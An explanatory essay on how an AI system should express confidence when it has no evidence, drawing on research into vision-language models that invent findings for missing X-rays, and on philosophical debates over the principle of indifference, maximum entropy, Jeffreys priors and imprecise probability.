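# How an AI should report confidence when it has no evidence

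## What it means to have no evidence

People sometimes ask an AI system about things it has no information about. A photo may have failed to upload, the user may have named someone who doesn't exist, or no one may ever have measured the quantity the user wants. The system can refuse to answer, give a single probability, or give a range, and each option has defenders among philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers. They disagree partly because "no evidence" can describe several different situations.

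Take a user who asks whether the attached chest X-ray shows pneumonia, when the file never arrived. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the chest X-rays people send with this question do show pneumonia. The system might:

- decline, and tell the user that no image came through;
- say 10%, the figure for scans of this kind in general;
- say 50%, because the answer is either yes or no and nothing it has received favours one over the other;
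- say "somewhere between 0 and 100%", which rules nothing out;
- invent a finding, such as a shadow at the base of the left lung.

Invented findings are common enough to have a name: Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, call them mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that they occur because the model fills in the most likely image for the question and answers about that. Models differ a good deal in how often they invent findings. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) left out the radiograph and asked several open-weight models whether a particular finding was present. Gemma-4-26B declined every time, while Qwen3-VL-32B said yes to 30.5% of the questions and Mistral-Small-4-119B to 1.6%.

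### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who would take either side of an even bet on rain has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* contrasts credence with full belief, in which a person simply believes a claim, disbelieves it, or suspends judgement. Suspending judgement may not be the same as having a credence of 0.5, and some of the dispute over the missing X-ray starts with this question.

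Evidence is anything available to the system that would make a well-informed reasoner favour one answer over another. A cloudy patch on the scan is evidence for pneumonia, but a file name like IMG_2047 is not. A base rate, such as the 10% in the example, is how often something is true across a class of similar cases, before anyone examines the case at hand.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. This does not take much knowledge of any particular day. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help with umbrellas. (Proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating its actual credence, test for more than calibration.)

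Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Researchers often use the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the subject, also counts expressions of uncertainty and partial abstentions, such as a refusal followed by a guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes replies that express uncertainty instead of answering directly. Under this broader definition, "between 0 and 100%" is also an abstention, and perhaps even "50%" is. The narrower definition, under which the system gives no answer at all, distinguishes the options in the X-ray case.

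### Five situations that look alike

In the X-ray case, the missing evidence is a scan that the user probably still has. The system cannot produce it by thinking longer, but the user might supply it in another message. The user also believes that the system already has the scan, which is not true in most other cases of ignorance. An input can also arrive and be useless. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each radiograph with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B replied 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest.

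When a model has never learned a fact, the evidence lies outside the conversation. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure about this as about a coin flip, but a dictionary would show that it means head. A search helps in such cases, while longer reasoning does not. The same is true of events that took place after a model's training data ends. Other facts can't be found by searching because nobody recorded them, such as how many people in Rome were asleep at the moment Caesar died. Kirichenko and colleagues label questions without a documented answer "answer unknown", and note that further details from the user would not make them answerable.

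A person predicting the flip of a fair coin is missing hardly any useful information. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, flipped coins 350,757 times and got 175,421 heads, which is 50.01%. Those flips do not favour heads over tails, and they strongly favour a chance of 50% over a chance of 52%, so a person who says 50% is reporting a figure that people have checked. Bartoš and colleagues also found that coins land on the side they started from 50.8% of the time, so anyone who saw which side faced up before the flip can do slightly better than even. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, is therefore very nearly right to use the fair coin as its example of a prediction that no additional context or training data would improve.

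Sometimes only the user has the information needed to answer. If a user thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and asks the model to name it, the model can't find that number by searching. The same problem often comes up in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model can ask for the missing detail, but Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the user may not know it either.

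Finally, the terms of a question may mean nothing. "Is the left drenth more sorvic than the right?" has the grammar of a yes-or-no question, but a credence needs a claim to attach to, and a sentence needs an interpretation before it expresses a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Only the asker can supply that interpretation. Real users do send such questions. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts reviewed 573 unanswerable questions about privacy policies and marked 4.18% of them as incomprehensible, including "any difficulties to occupy the privacy assistant". A model cannot always tell nonsense from its own ignorance, because a word like "drenth" could be a typing error or a trade term that was missing from its training data.

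### Chance and lack of knowledge

Statisticians usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. More information removes only the epistemic kind. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates both with a coin flip in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). Before the flip, people happily put heads at 50–50. Spiegelhalter then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it up and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat 50–50, although their uncertainty is now entirely epistemic.

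A single probability cannot show whether it rests on knowledge or ignorance, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman prove with a coin. Let α be the coin's chance of landing heads. If someone knows that the coin is fair, α is 1/2 and the probability of heads is 1/2. If someone knows nothing about the coin and treats every α from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability of heads is the average of α over that range, ∫₀¹ α dα, which is also 1/2. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge".

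One common formula does separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it needs the whole distribution of belief about α, not just the final probability. It uses entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits; a fair coin flip has one bit. The share due to chance is the entropy that would remain, on average, if you learned α. The rest is due to lack of knowledge. Here is what the formula gives for three coins, each with a probability of heads of 1/2, and what that probability becomes if a trial flip lands heads.

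| What the guesser knows about the coin | Due to chance | Due to lack of knowledge | Probability of heads after one trial head |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Nothing; every α is equally likely | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 2/3 |
| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |

The difference between these coins doesn't matter to someone who must bet immediately, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way for using a single probability. It matters a great deal to someone who can wait for a trial flip, because the flip would show how a two-headed or two-tailed coin will always land but wouldn't help predict the fair coin. The fair coin and the unknown coin differ in the weight of evidence, meaning how much evidence lies behind the credence. AI systems can often wait while they ask the user something, run a search or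 hand the question to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) ties the distinction to the choice among these actions, matching ambiguous requests with clarification and missing facts with retrieval or deferral.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the table suggests. By the entropy formula, the coin with either two heads or two tails has maximal epistemic uncertainty, because the two candidates disagree completely about the next flip. Kirchhof and colleagues contrast this with a definition from Wimmer and colleagues, under which epistemic uncertainty shrinks as candidates are ruled out. By that definition almost none is left, because only two candidates remain. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments on trained neural networks in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across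 a wide range of methods, so the two estimates were largely redundant.

An uncertainty can also move from one category to another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's earlier view that the labels make sense only within a particular model of analysis. For example, the uncertainty about the missing X-ray looks like chance if we treat the X-ray as a draw from a large pile of scans, one in ten of which shows pneumonia, but it looks like lack of knowledge if the user can send the file again. Kirchhof and colleagues think such shifts are routine with chatbots, because a chatbot can nearly always ask another question.

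*It's all in your head* (2026) makes the more radical claim that every probability expresses a rational degree of belief, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. That may well be right, but the coins in the table would still differ, because being sure that α is 1/2 is different from having no idea what α is.

### Why a total absence of evidence is rare

Philosophers have to imagine a reasoner with no evidence at all. David Lewis called it a superbaby, an agent at the very beginning of its epistemic life. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) uses the superbaby to examine what credences should look like before any evidence comes in. A language model is very different because it has been trained on an enormous amount of writing, probably including a fair amount about how common pneumonia is. That base rate is itself evidence. If 10%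 of such scans show pneumonia, a well-informed reasoner asked about a scan it hasn't seen will favour "no".

The question itself also carries information. People usually ask about pneumonia because someone has a cough or a doctor is worried. Asadi and colleagues showed how well a model can do from the wording alone. They trained a small text-only language model on ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every leading image-reading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It relied on textual cues and regularities in how the benchmark was built.

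Those regularities may have little to do with patients, and a clue that helps on one set of questions can be useless on another. Lotfinia and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model that also reads only text. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, but only 46.4% on 1,400 others, where the correct answer was yes for 650 and no for 750. Answering no every time would have scored 53.6% on those 1,400 questions.

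Those 1,400 questions came close to providing no evidence, but only because the researchers had designed them that way. For each of 13 findings, they chose 50 scans that showed it and 50 that did not, so the name of the finding was no clue to the answer. Even then, anyone who knew about this design would have had excellent evidence for a probability of 50% on each of those findings, much as with the coin.

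In most practical cases, then, "no evidence" means only that nothing distinguishes this case from others of its kind. The missing scan is an example. Sometimes there is even less to go on, as when a reader who knows no Swahili has to say whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That reader has no obvious set of similar cases to count, so whatever credence they ought to have must be based on something else.

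## Giving every possibility the same probability

Suppose a reader who knows no Swahili is told that "kichwa" means either "head" or "tail". The reader has no reason to favour either meaning, so the principle of indifference assigns each a credence of 1/2. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* states the rule for any number of cases. If n possibilities exclude one another and together cover everything that could be true, and you have no evidence about which of them is true, each should get a credence of 1/n. "Head" and "part of the body" can't get 1/2 each, because a head is a part of the body and so the two possibilities overlap. "Head" and "tail" cover everything only because the question rules out other meanings, such as "elbow".

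The idea is nearly as old as probability theory. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, traces it from a note Leibniz wrote in 1678 through to the astronomers of the next century. Daniel Bernoulli, for example, knew of six planets, all with orbits within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator. An orbit could tilt by as much as 90 degrees, so Bernoulli gave each planet a 1 in 12 chance of lying so close, and all six together about 3 chances in 10 million. Pierre-Simon Laplace then defined the probability of an event in general as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes defined the principle and immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions.

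Bernoulli's calculation mixes the idea that people without information should spread their credence evenly with the idea that nature, left to itself, produces each case equally often. You can accept the first without predicting anything about planets.

### Arguments for equal credences

The philosopher Roger White has defended the principle in several ways. The simplest starts from the thought that confidence should follow the evidence:

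1. How confident you should be in a claim depends only on how well your evidence supports it.
2. If your evidence supports "head" no more than "tail", and "tail" no more than "head", it supports them equally.
3. So you should be equally confident in both.
4. Exactly one of them is true, so your credences add up to 1, and each is 1/2.

Critics mostly attack the inference from "neither claim has more support" to "both claims have equal support". Evidence about two claims can be too thin or too different in kind to compare. If the support were equal, a small extra clue for one claim should make it the better supported, but this often doesn't seem to happen with claims we know almost nothing about. Norton also disputes the use of a numerical probability to represent ignorance, though he agrees that people should treat the two claims alike.

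White also argues from a rule that nearly everyone accepts. If you know that 90% of the balls in an urn are black, and nothing else about the ball in your hand, you should be 90% confident that it is black. Of the two statements "kichwa means head" and "kichwa means tail", exactly half are true, and you know nothing else about them, so by the same rule you should be 50% confident in each. Wilcox (2020), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View*, defends the same conclusion but rejects this argument for it. Someone who knows that 90% of the balls are black also knows that exactly one of the statements "it's black" and "it's white" is true, so half of them are true, yet would rightly be 90% confident that the ball is black. The proportion of balls evidently matters more than the proportion of statements, so people can accept the rule for balls without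 applying it to statements.

White has another argument that uses a fair coin, which *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post, presents as a defence of the old-fashioned answer of 1/2. Let p be any statement you know nothing about. Someone who does know whether p is true takes the labels "p" and "not p" and puts the true one on the heads side of the coin and the false one on the tails side, covering the coin's own markings. You flip it, and "p" lands face up. The argument then runs:

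1. Before the flip, your credence in heads was 1/2.
2. You can't tell which label covers heads, so seeing "p" gives you no clue about heads, and your credence in heads is still 1/2.
3. Since "p" is face up, p is true exactly if the coin landed heads. Your credence in p is therefore 1/2 now.
4. The flip of a fair coin is no evidence about p, so your credence in p should have been 1/2 all along.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that seeing "p" gives you no clue about heads. Suppose you began with a credence of 10% in p. You would then think that the "p" label was probably on the tails side, so seeing it land face up would lower your credence in heads to 10%. This reasoning is consistent with the laws of probability. White can reply that a person without evidence should not start at 10%, but that assumes what the coin argument was supposed to prove.

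Wilcox's own argument for equal credences uses two urns. Every ball in the first is black or white, and every ball in the second is one of ten colours, including black. You know nothing about the proportions, and the balls in an urn could all be the same colour. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and you win a million dollars if the ball you choose is black. Wilcox expects you to choose the ball from the first urn, and thinks you would be right to, because your confidence in any one colour should fall as the number of possible colours grows. Equal credences fall in this way, giving black a probability of 1/2 in the first urn and 1/10 in the second. Someone who answers "between 0 and 1" for both urns can't explain the choice.

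Your confidence can fall without being spread equally over the colours. You could give black 0.6 and white 0.4 in one urn, divide your confidence unevenly among ten colours in the other, and your confidence would still fall. Wilcox answers that swapping the colours around, or replacing the balls with cubes, shouldn't change your credences, and only equal credences stay the same under every swap. A more serious worry is that the intuition may come from background knowledge. Most of us have some idea of how people fill urns, and someone with ten colours to hand will probably use several. Wilcox asks readers to imagine having no such knowledge, but it's hard to be sure that they manage it.

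Other arguments for equal probabilities appeal to accuracy, including one by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that Eva lists among the published defences. Suppose your penalty is the square of the distance between your credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A credence of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. A credence of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it's false. The credence with the smallest worst-case penalty is 0.5. This gives a cautious person a good reason to choose it, but the reason depends on an attitude to risk as well as on the evidence.

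### The answer depends on how you divide the cases

Suppose all you know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. How likely is the next cube to have a side of at most half a metre? If you spread your credence evenly over side lengths from 0 to 1, the answer is 1/2. But you could just as well spread it evenly over volumes, which also run from 0 to 1. A cube with a side of 1/2 has a volume of (1/2)³ = 1/8, so the answer is then 1/8. Spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4. All three are answers to the same question, because the cubes with sides of at most 1/2 are exactly the cubes with face areas of at most 1/4 and volumes of at most 1/8. Van Fraassen uses cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, gets the same three fractions, and considers the example devastating on its own.

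Giving every possibility the same probability can also lead to contradictions when the quantity isn't continuous. Norton repeats Keynes's example of a book you haven't seen. You have no more reason to think that the cover is red than that it isn't, so you give red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, you give black 1/2 and blue 1/2. Your probabilities for three incompatible colours then add up to 3/2, which is more than the maximum of 1.

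In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the example of an alien starship. If you list a hundred things the aliens might do, one of which is killing everyone, and give each the same probability, the danger is 1%. If you list two hundred, it falls to 0.5%. Alexander rejects this reasoning because nothing makes the items equally specific or equally likely. But if you divide the cases into "they kill everyone" and "they don't", equal probabilities put the danger at 50%.

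White thinks that the cube problem comes from a mistake about evidence, not from the principle itself. Suppose your evidence favours neither half of the range of side lengths, and none of the eight equal slices of the range of volumes. A side of at most 1/2 means a volume of at most 1/8, which is the lowest slice. So your evidence supports a volume between 1/8 and 1/4 exactly as well as a volume between 1/8 and 1. That can't be right, because the wider range contains the narrower one and much more. We reached this absurdity without mentioning probabilities, so at least one of the two judgements about what the evidence favours must be false.

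I think this is a fair defence of the principle as a statement about evidence, but people still can't use the principle because they don't know which judgement to give up.

Meacham (2014), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, argues that White's defence fails and that rival divisions exist in every case. Even when a prize is behind one of three doors, someone could divide the possibilities by inverse distance along the wall instead of by door. Wilcox replies that we can usually see which division is correct, and limits the principle to cases that have a correct division. Wilcox seems right about the doors, since few people would choose inverse distances over "door 1, door 2, door 3", but no division is as obvious for the cubes.

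### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander does endorse equal probabilities when you are totally uncertain whether a statement is true. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* says you should give a statement like "bloxors are greeblic" a 50% probability, and that anyone who prefers another number needs a specific argument for it.

Answering 50% causes problems when there is more than one such question. Suppose you also say 50% to "are bloxors grue?" and 50% to "are bloxors both greeblic and grue?" Together, the three answers leave no probability for bloxors that are greeblic but not grue, so you have become certain that if bloxors are greeblic, they are grue, without knowing what either word means. And if you give 50% to each of the four possible combinations (both, neither, only greeblic, only grue), the total is 200%.

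In *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024*, a thread on the forum The Motte, one commenter on Alexander's claim found a similar problem with counting. If each of 100 bloxors independently has a 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that at least 70 are greeblic is only about 0.004%. That is a very confident estimate for someone who knows nothing about bloxors. Another commenter suggested treating the proportion of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every proportion is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, but every count from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1/101, so the chance of at least 70 rises to 31/101, or about 31%. The two models differ in the same way as the fair coin and the unknown coin.

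According to the thread, Alexander replies to the problem of combinations that you should be neutral only about elementary statements. "Greeblic" and "grue" then get 50% each, and "both" gets 25% if the two are independent. These numbers are consistent, but as a commenter objected, someone who doesn't understand the words can't tell which statements are elementary, since "greeblic" might itself mean "round and red".

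### Attempts to find the right division

Dividing the cases as finely as possible only sometimes gives cases that are equally probable. With two tossed coins, splitting "one head" into its two versions gives four cases, each with the correct probability of 1/4. Norton points out that this works because we know how people toss coins. If the two coins are in a collector's display, the collector probably wants to show one of each side, so the four cases are not equally probable. Some things also have no finest division. You can cut the colours of the spectrum into ever narrower bands, and bands of equal width in wavelength are unequal in frequency. The band from 400 to 500 nanometres covers about 150 terahertz, while the band from 600 to 700 covers about 70.

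The physicist E. T. Jaynes championed a more general method, maximum entropy. Among all the sets of probabilities that fit what you know, you choose the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which makes the outcome as unpredictable as your information allows. If you know only that there are n cases, the result is 1/n for each, so the principle of indifference is a special case. The method can also use partial information. Suppose you know that a die's average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives probabilities that rise steadily from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six. But you have to supply the list of cases. For a continuous quantity you must also say which scale counts as even, and the cube factory comes out at 1/2 if you choose side length and 1/8 if you choose volume.

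Jaynes tried to settle the choice of scale with transformation groups. A transformation here changes how you describe a problem without changing the problem, such as measuring in feet instead of metres. If your ignorance is the same before and after the change, your probabilities should be too. For a positive quantity whose units don't matter, the range from a to b must therefore get the same probability as the range from ka to kb, for any positive k. Only a density proportional to 1/x satisfies this, which makes the probability of a range proportional to log b − log a.

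This does make the answers for the cubes consistent, as van Fraassen shows. Suppose the sides run from 0.1 to 1 metre. The probability of a side of at most 1/2 metre is log 5 / log 10, or about 70%. If you work with volumes instead, it is log 125 / log 1000, also about 70%, because cubing multiplies both logarithms by three. But the answer now depends heavily on the smallest size. If the factory can make cubes with sides as small as 0.01 metres, the probability rises to about 85%, and if there is no smallest size, the formula gives no answer.

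Jaynes's method also fails on a mixture of wine and water. Suppose a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of the two, with at least 1 of each, and we want the probability that at least half is water. Van Fraassen reports a calculation by Peter Milne in which the logarithmic rule gives 27% when applied to the proportion of water and 50% when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes accepted that the ambiguity remains in this case, and that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine probabilities until someone specifies which changes leave the problem the same. Anyone who can specify those changes already knows something about the problem.

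The statistician Harold Jeffreys took a different route. A Jeffreys prior is a starting distribution for an unknown quantity θ that depends on how informative an observation would be at each value of θ:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = E[(∂ log f(X | θ) / ∂θ)²].

Here f(X | θ) is the probability of observing X if the true value is θ, and I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how well the observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a coin with chance α of landing heads, I(α) = 1/(α(1 − α)), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(α(1 − α)). This puts extra weight on strongly biased coins. The probability of heads on the first flip is still 1/2, but after one head it rises to 3/4, compared with 2/3 if every α is initially treated as equally likely.

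A Jeffreys prior gives the same answer whether you describe the cubes by side or by volume, but to calculate it you have to know how you will observe them. If you plan to measure the next cube with a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length, the prior is even over side lengths, and the probability of a side of at most 1/2 is 1/2. If you plan to weigh it on a scale whose typical error is the same at every weight, the prior is even over volumes, and the probability is 1/8. It's strange that the choice of instrument should affect what you believe about a cube before you measure it.

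### Do rival rules do any better?

Defenders of equal credences can reply that rival approaches have the same problem. Gustafsson's *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) proves such a result for choices. Suppose you have no probabilities for the weather, and your options have the following payoffs.

| Option | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
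| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If rain and snow count as a single case, "wet", then A pays 2 when it's dry and 1 when it's wet, and B pays the reverse. With no reason to expect either weather, you should rank A and B equally. If splitting "wet" into rain and snow makes no difference, they still rank equally in the table. Swapping dry and snow turns B into C, so B and C rank equally too, and therefore so do A and C. But C pays at least as much as A in every weather, and more in rain, so C is clearly better.

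One way out is to let the ranking depend on how you split the cases, which is what critics hold against equal credences. Another is to deny that C beats A, as people do if they judge each option only by its worst outcome, which is 1 for both. A third is to refuse to rank mirror-image options equally, even though you have no reason to expect one kind of weather over another. The remaining two are to let a new option change how you rank the old ones, or to deny that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on the division of cases, but adds that this doesn't show which division to use. The proof therefore removes a reason for preferring the rivals but doesn't solve the cube factory puzzle.

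### What always saying 50% would mean for an AI

If an AI system says 50% to every yes-or-no question it has no evidence about, the way users word their questions determines how the possibilities are divided. Suppose a user tries to send a photo of a car, but the photo never arrives, and the user asks whether the car is red, then whether it is black, then whether it is blue. If the system says 50% each time, a user who trusts it should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the car is red, and the same for black and for blue. The three tickets cost $1.50 and at most one can win, so the user loses at least 50 cents whatever colour the car is.

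Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question causes a similar problem with quantities. Suppose the user invents a company and asks whether it has more than 10 employees, and then whether it has more than 1,000. If the system answers 50% to both, it leaves no probability that the company has between 11 and 1,000 employees. If the questions come in separate conversations, the system can't detect the conflict.

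An AI could avoid contradicting itself by choosing one list of possibilities and calculating every answer from it. If the list had ten car colours, the AI would give a 10% probability that a car is red. But a language model's training data includes a lot about cars, including that white ones are more common than purple ones, so there is little reason to treat the colours alike. Alexander similarly argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that if 50% seems wrong to you as an answer, that is because you know something about the question.

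To check whether 50% is reasonable, the system can ask whether swapping the two answers would change anything it knows. "Head" and "tail" pass this check for someone who knows no Swahili. "Red" and "not red" fail because "not red" includes every other colour. "Pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" fail if most scans of that kind are clear. Even "greeblic" and "not greeblic" are doubtful, since most adjectives don't apply to most things. A company's headcount has no natural halfway point, so the system would have to choose a scale before equal credences could give it any number.

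## Giving a range instead of a number

The principle of indifference implies that your credence in heads should be 1/2 for a coin you know nothing about, the same as for a coin you know to be fair. Some philosophers and statisticians think no single number is right for the unknown coin, and that you should instead give its probability of heads as the range from 0 to 1.

A set of probabilities used in place of a single number is called an imprecise probability. For the fair coin, the set has one member, {0.5}. For the unknown coin, it contains every number from 0 to 1, the widest possible range, which is called a vacuous report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has an ordinary probability for every claim, and your opinion is whatever the members agree on. If their probabilities for rain run from 0.5 to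 0.7, your lower probability is 0.5 and your upper probability is 0.7. When new evidence comes in, each member updates separately in the usual way.

Giving a range avoids the contradictions that come from always saying 50%. Someone who answers "0 to 1" to all three questions about greeblic and grue bloxors isn't forced to be certain that a bloxor with one property has the other, because each committee member can give consistent answers and the members disagree about everything else. The same person wouldn't pay 50 cents each for tickets on a red, a black and a blue car, because each ticket is worthless according to some members.

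The ranges leave out part of what the committee agrees on. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion, the probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. But every member's probabilities for blue and yellow add up to 2/3, which the two ranges alone don't show. For this reason, most theorists treat the set of members' probabilities as the belief and the range as a summary of it.

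### Weight and balance

The philosopher James M. Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is the direction it points and how strongly, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. The idea goes back to Keynes, who observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". If you have watched a hundred tosses of a coin and about half were heads, your evidence is as evenly balanced as it is for a coin you have never seen, but you have much more of it. Joyce thinks your beliefs should reflect this difference, which is lost if your credence in heads is 1/2 for both coins. It is kept if your credence is exactly 0.5 for the coin you have watched and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the other.

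Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference shows up in how strongly a credence resists change, which they call its resilience. If you treat every bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, one head raises your credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. If you first see 50 heads in 100 tosses, your credence is again 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 52/103, or about 50.5%. Precise credences therefore do reflect the weight of the evidence, though the number for the next toss doesn't show it.

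This seems right, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin to a bet on the unknown one, as many people do. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961, using the urn with 90 marbles. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For a bettor with precise probabilities, the first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red. A bettor who uses ranges can have both preferences because they dislike bets whose odds they don't know.

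That dislike may not be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation that people apply a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet at unknown odds may well know more than you do. Some experiments also suggest that the dislike is less common than theorists used to think.

*Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry* (De Cooman and Miranda, 2007) gives a better argument for ranges, one that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in bets. Bet A wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and bet B does the reverse. With the fair coin you are indifferent between the bets, so an extra cent on the prize for A would make you take A. With the unknown coin you also have no reason to prefer either bet, but the extra cent would hardly be enough to make you choose A, because the coin might almost always land tails. De Cooman and Miranda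 call this indecision, and point out that a person with a single credence of 1/2 has to treat it as indifference.

The width of the range is not a reliable measure of how much evidence you have. If one witness tells you that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one tells you that it favours tails, you have a wide range and a fair amount of evidence. You can also have a narrow range and little evidence, as in an example of Joyce's that Vallinder repeats in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. An urn contains biased coins in matching pairs, so that for every coin that lands heads with chance α there is another with chance 1 − α. Someone draws one. You have no idea how it is biased, yet the probability of heads is exactly 1/2, because the biases in each pair cancel out.

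The shape of the set can matter too. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes, imagine three tennis matches. In the first, you know the players are evenly matched, in the second, you have never heard of either player, and in the third, you know one player is far better but not which one. The second and third matches both give a range from about 0 to about 1, but in the third you can more or less rule out the middle.

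### Is complete ignorance a probability at all?

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, accepts the principle of indifference and blames its paradoxes on the assumption that ignorance must be represented by a probability. In a puzzle of Keynes's, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Treating the three cases equally gives France a probability of 1/3, but merging Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles" raises it to 1/2. Most people blame the equal treatment. Norton concludes that France should get the same degree of belief on both lists, and that "the British Isles" should get the same degree as "Ireland" alone. Probabilities can't do this, because the probability of the British Isles must be the sum of the probabilities of Ireland and Great Britain.

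Norton describes a case where you can't insist that one description is the right one, as you still could with the two lists in this example. A glass contains wine and water, and all you know is that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water must then also be between 1/2 and 2. Spreading your credence evenly over the first ratio gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine, but spreading it evenly over the second gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more wine than water. The two descriptions are the same except that "water" and "wine" are swapped, so nothing could make one of them the right one.

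Norton's positive argument uses a code. You are about to receive a numbered message about two things that may or may not happen, "land" and "sea". Each number has opposite meanings in code books A and B. For example, 6 means "sea" in book A and "not sea" in book B. You assume that book A is in use and then learn that it's book B.

1. If you know nothing about land or sea, the switch makes no difference to how strongly you believe message 6. So "sea" and "not sea" get the same degree of belief.
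2. By the same reasoning, "sea but not land" gets the same degree as its opposite, "land or not sea".
3. A claim can't have less support than another claim that entails it. So "sea" has at least as much as "sea but not land", and "land or not sea" has at least as much as "not sea".
4. Going from "sea but not land" to "sea", then "not sea", then "land or not sea", support never falls. But by step 2 the last claim has the same support as the first, so all four are equal.

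Repeating this for the other messages gives the same value to every claim that could be either true or false, which no probability can do. The probability of "sea" is the sum of the probabilities of "sea but not land" and "sea and land". If all three were equal, they would all be 0, and "not sea" would have to be 1.

You might object to step 2 because "sea but not land" describes one combination of the two events and its opposite describes three. Norton can answer that this matters only if the combinations are about equally likely, which you don't know. His ignorance value is not itself a range, and he doubts that imprecise probability can supply the logic he wants. Still, a vacuous report has the feature he argues for, since it gives "0 to 1" to each of these claims.

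The statistician Peter Walley reached the vacuous report from two principles, which Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, set out. The symmetry principle tells you not to favour any possibility over another. The embedding principle tells you that the probability of a claim should not depend on the list of alternatives it appears in. If you know nothing about a car's colour, your answer for "red" should be the same whether the list has two colours or twelve. Single numbers can't satisfy both principles, since symmetry gives 1/2 for one list and 1/12 for the other. Walley proved that only the vacuous report can, and the main idea fits in a few lines:

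1. Put the claim in a list of n alternatives. By symmetry they all have the same lower probability. Lower probabilities of competing alternatives can't add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/n.
2. By embedding, the claim has the same lower probability however long the list is. It must therefore be 0.
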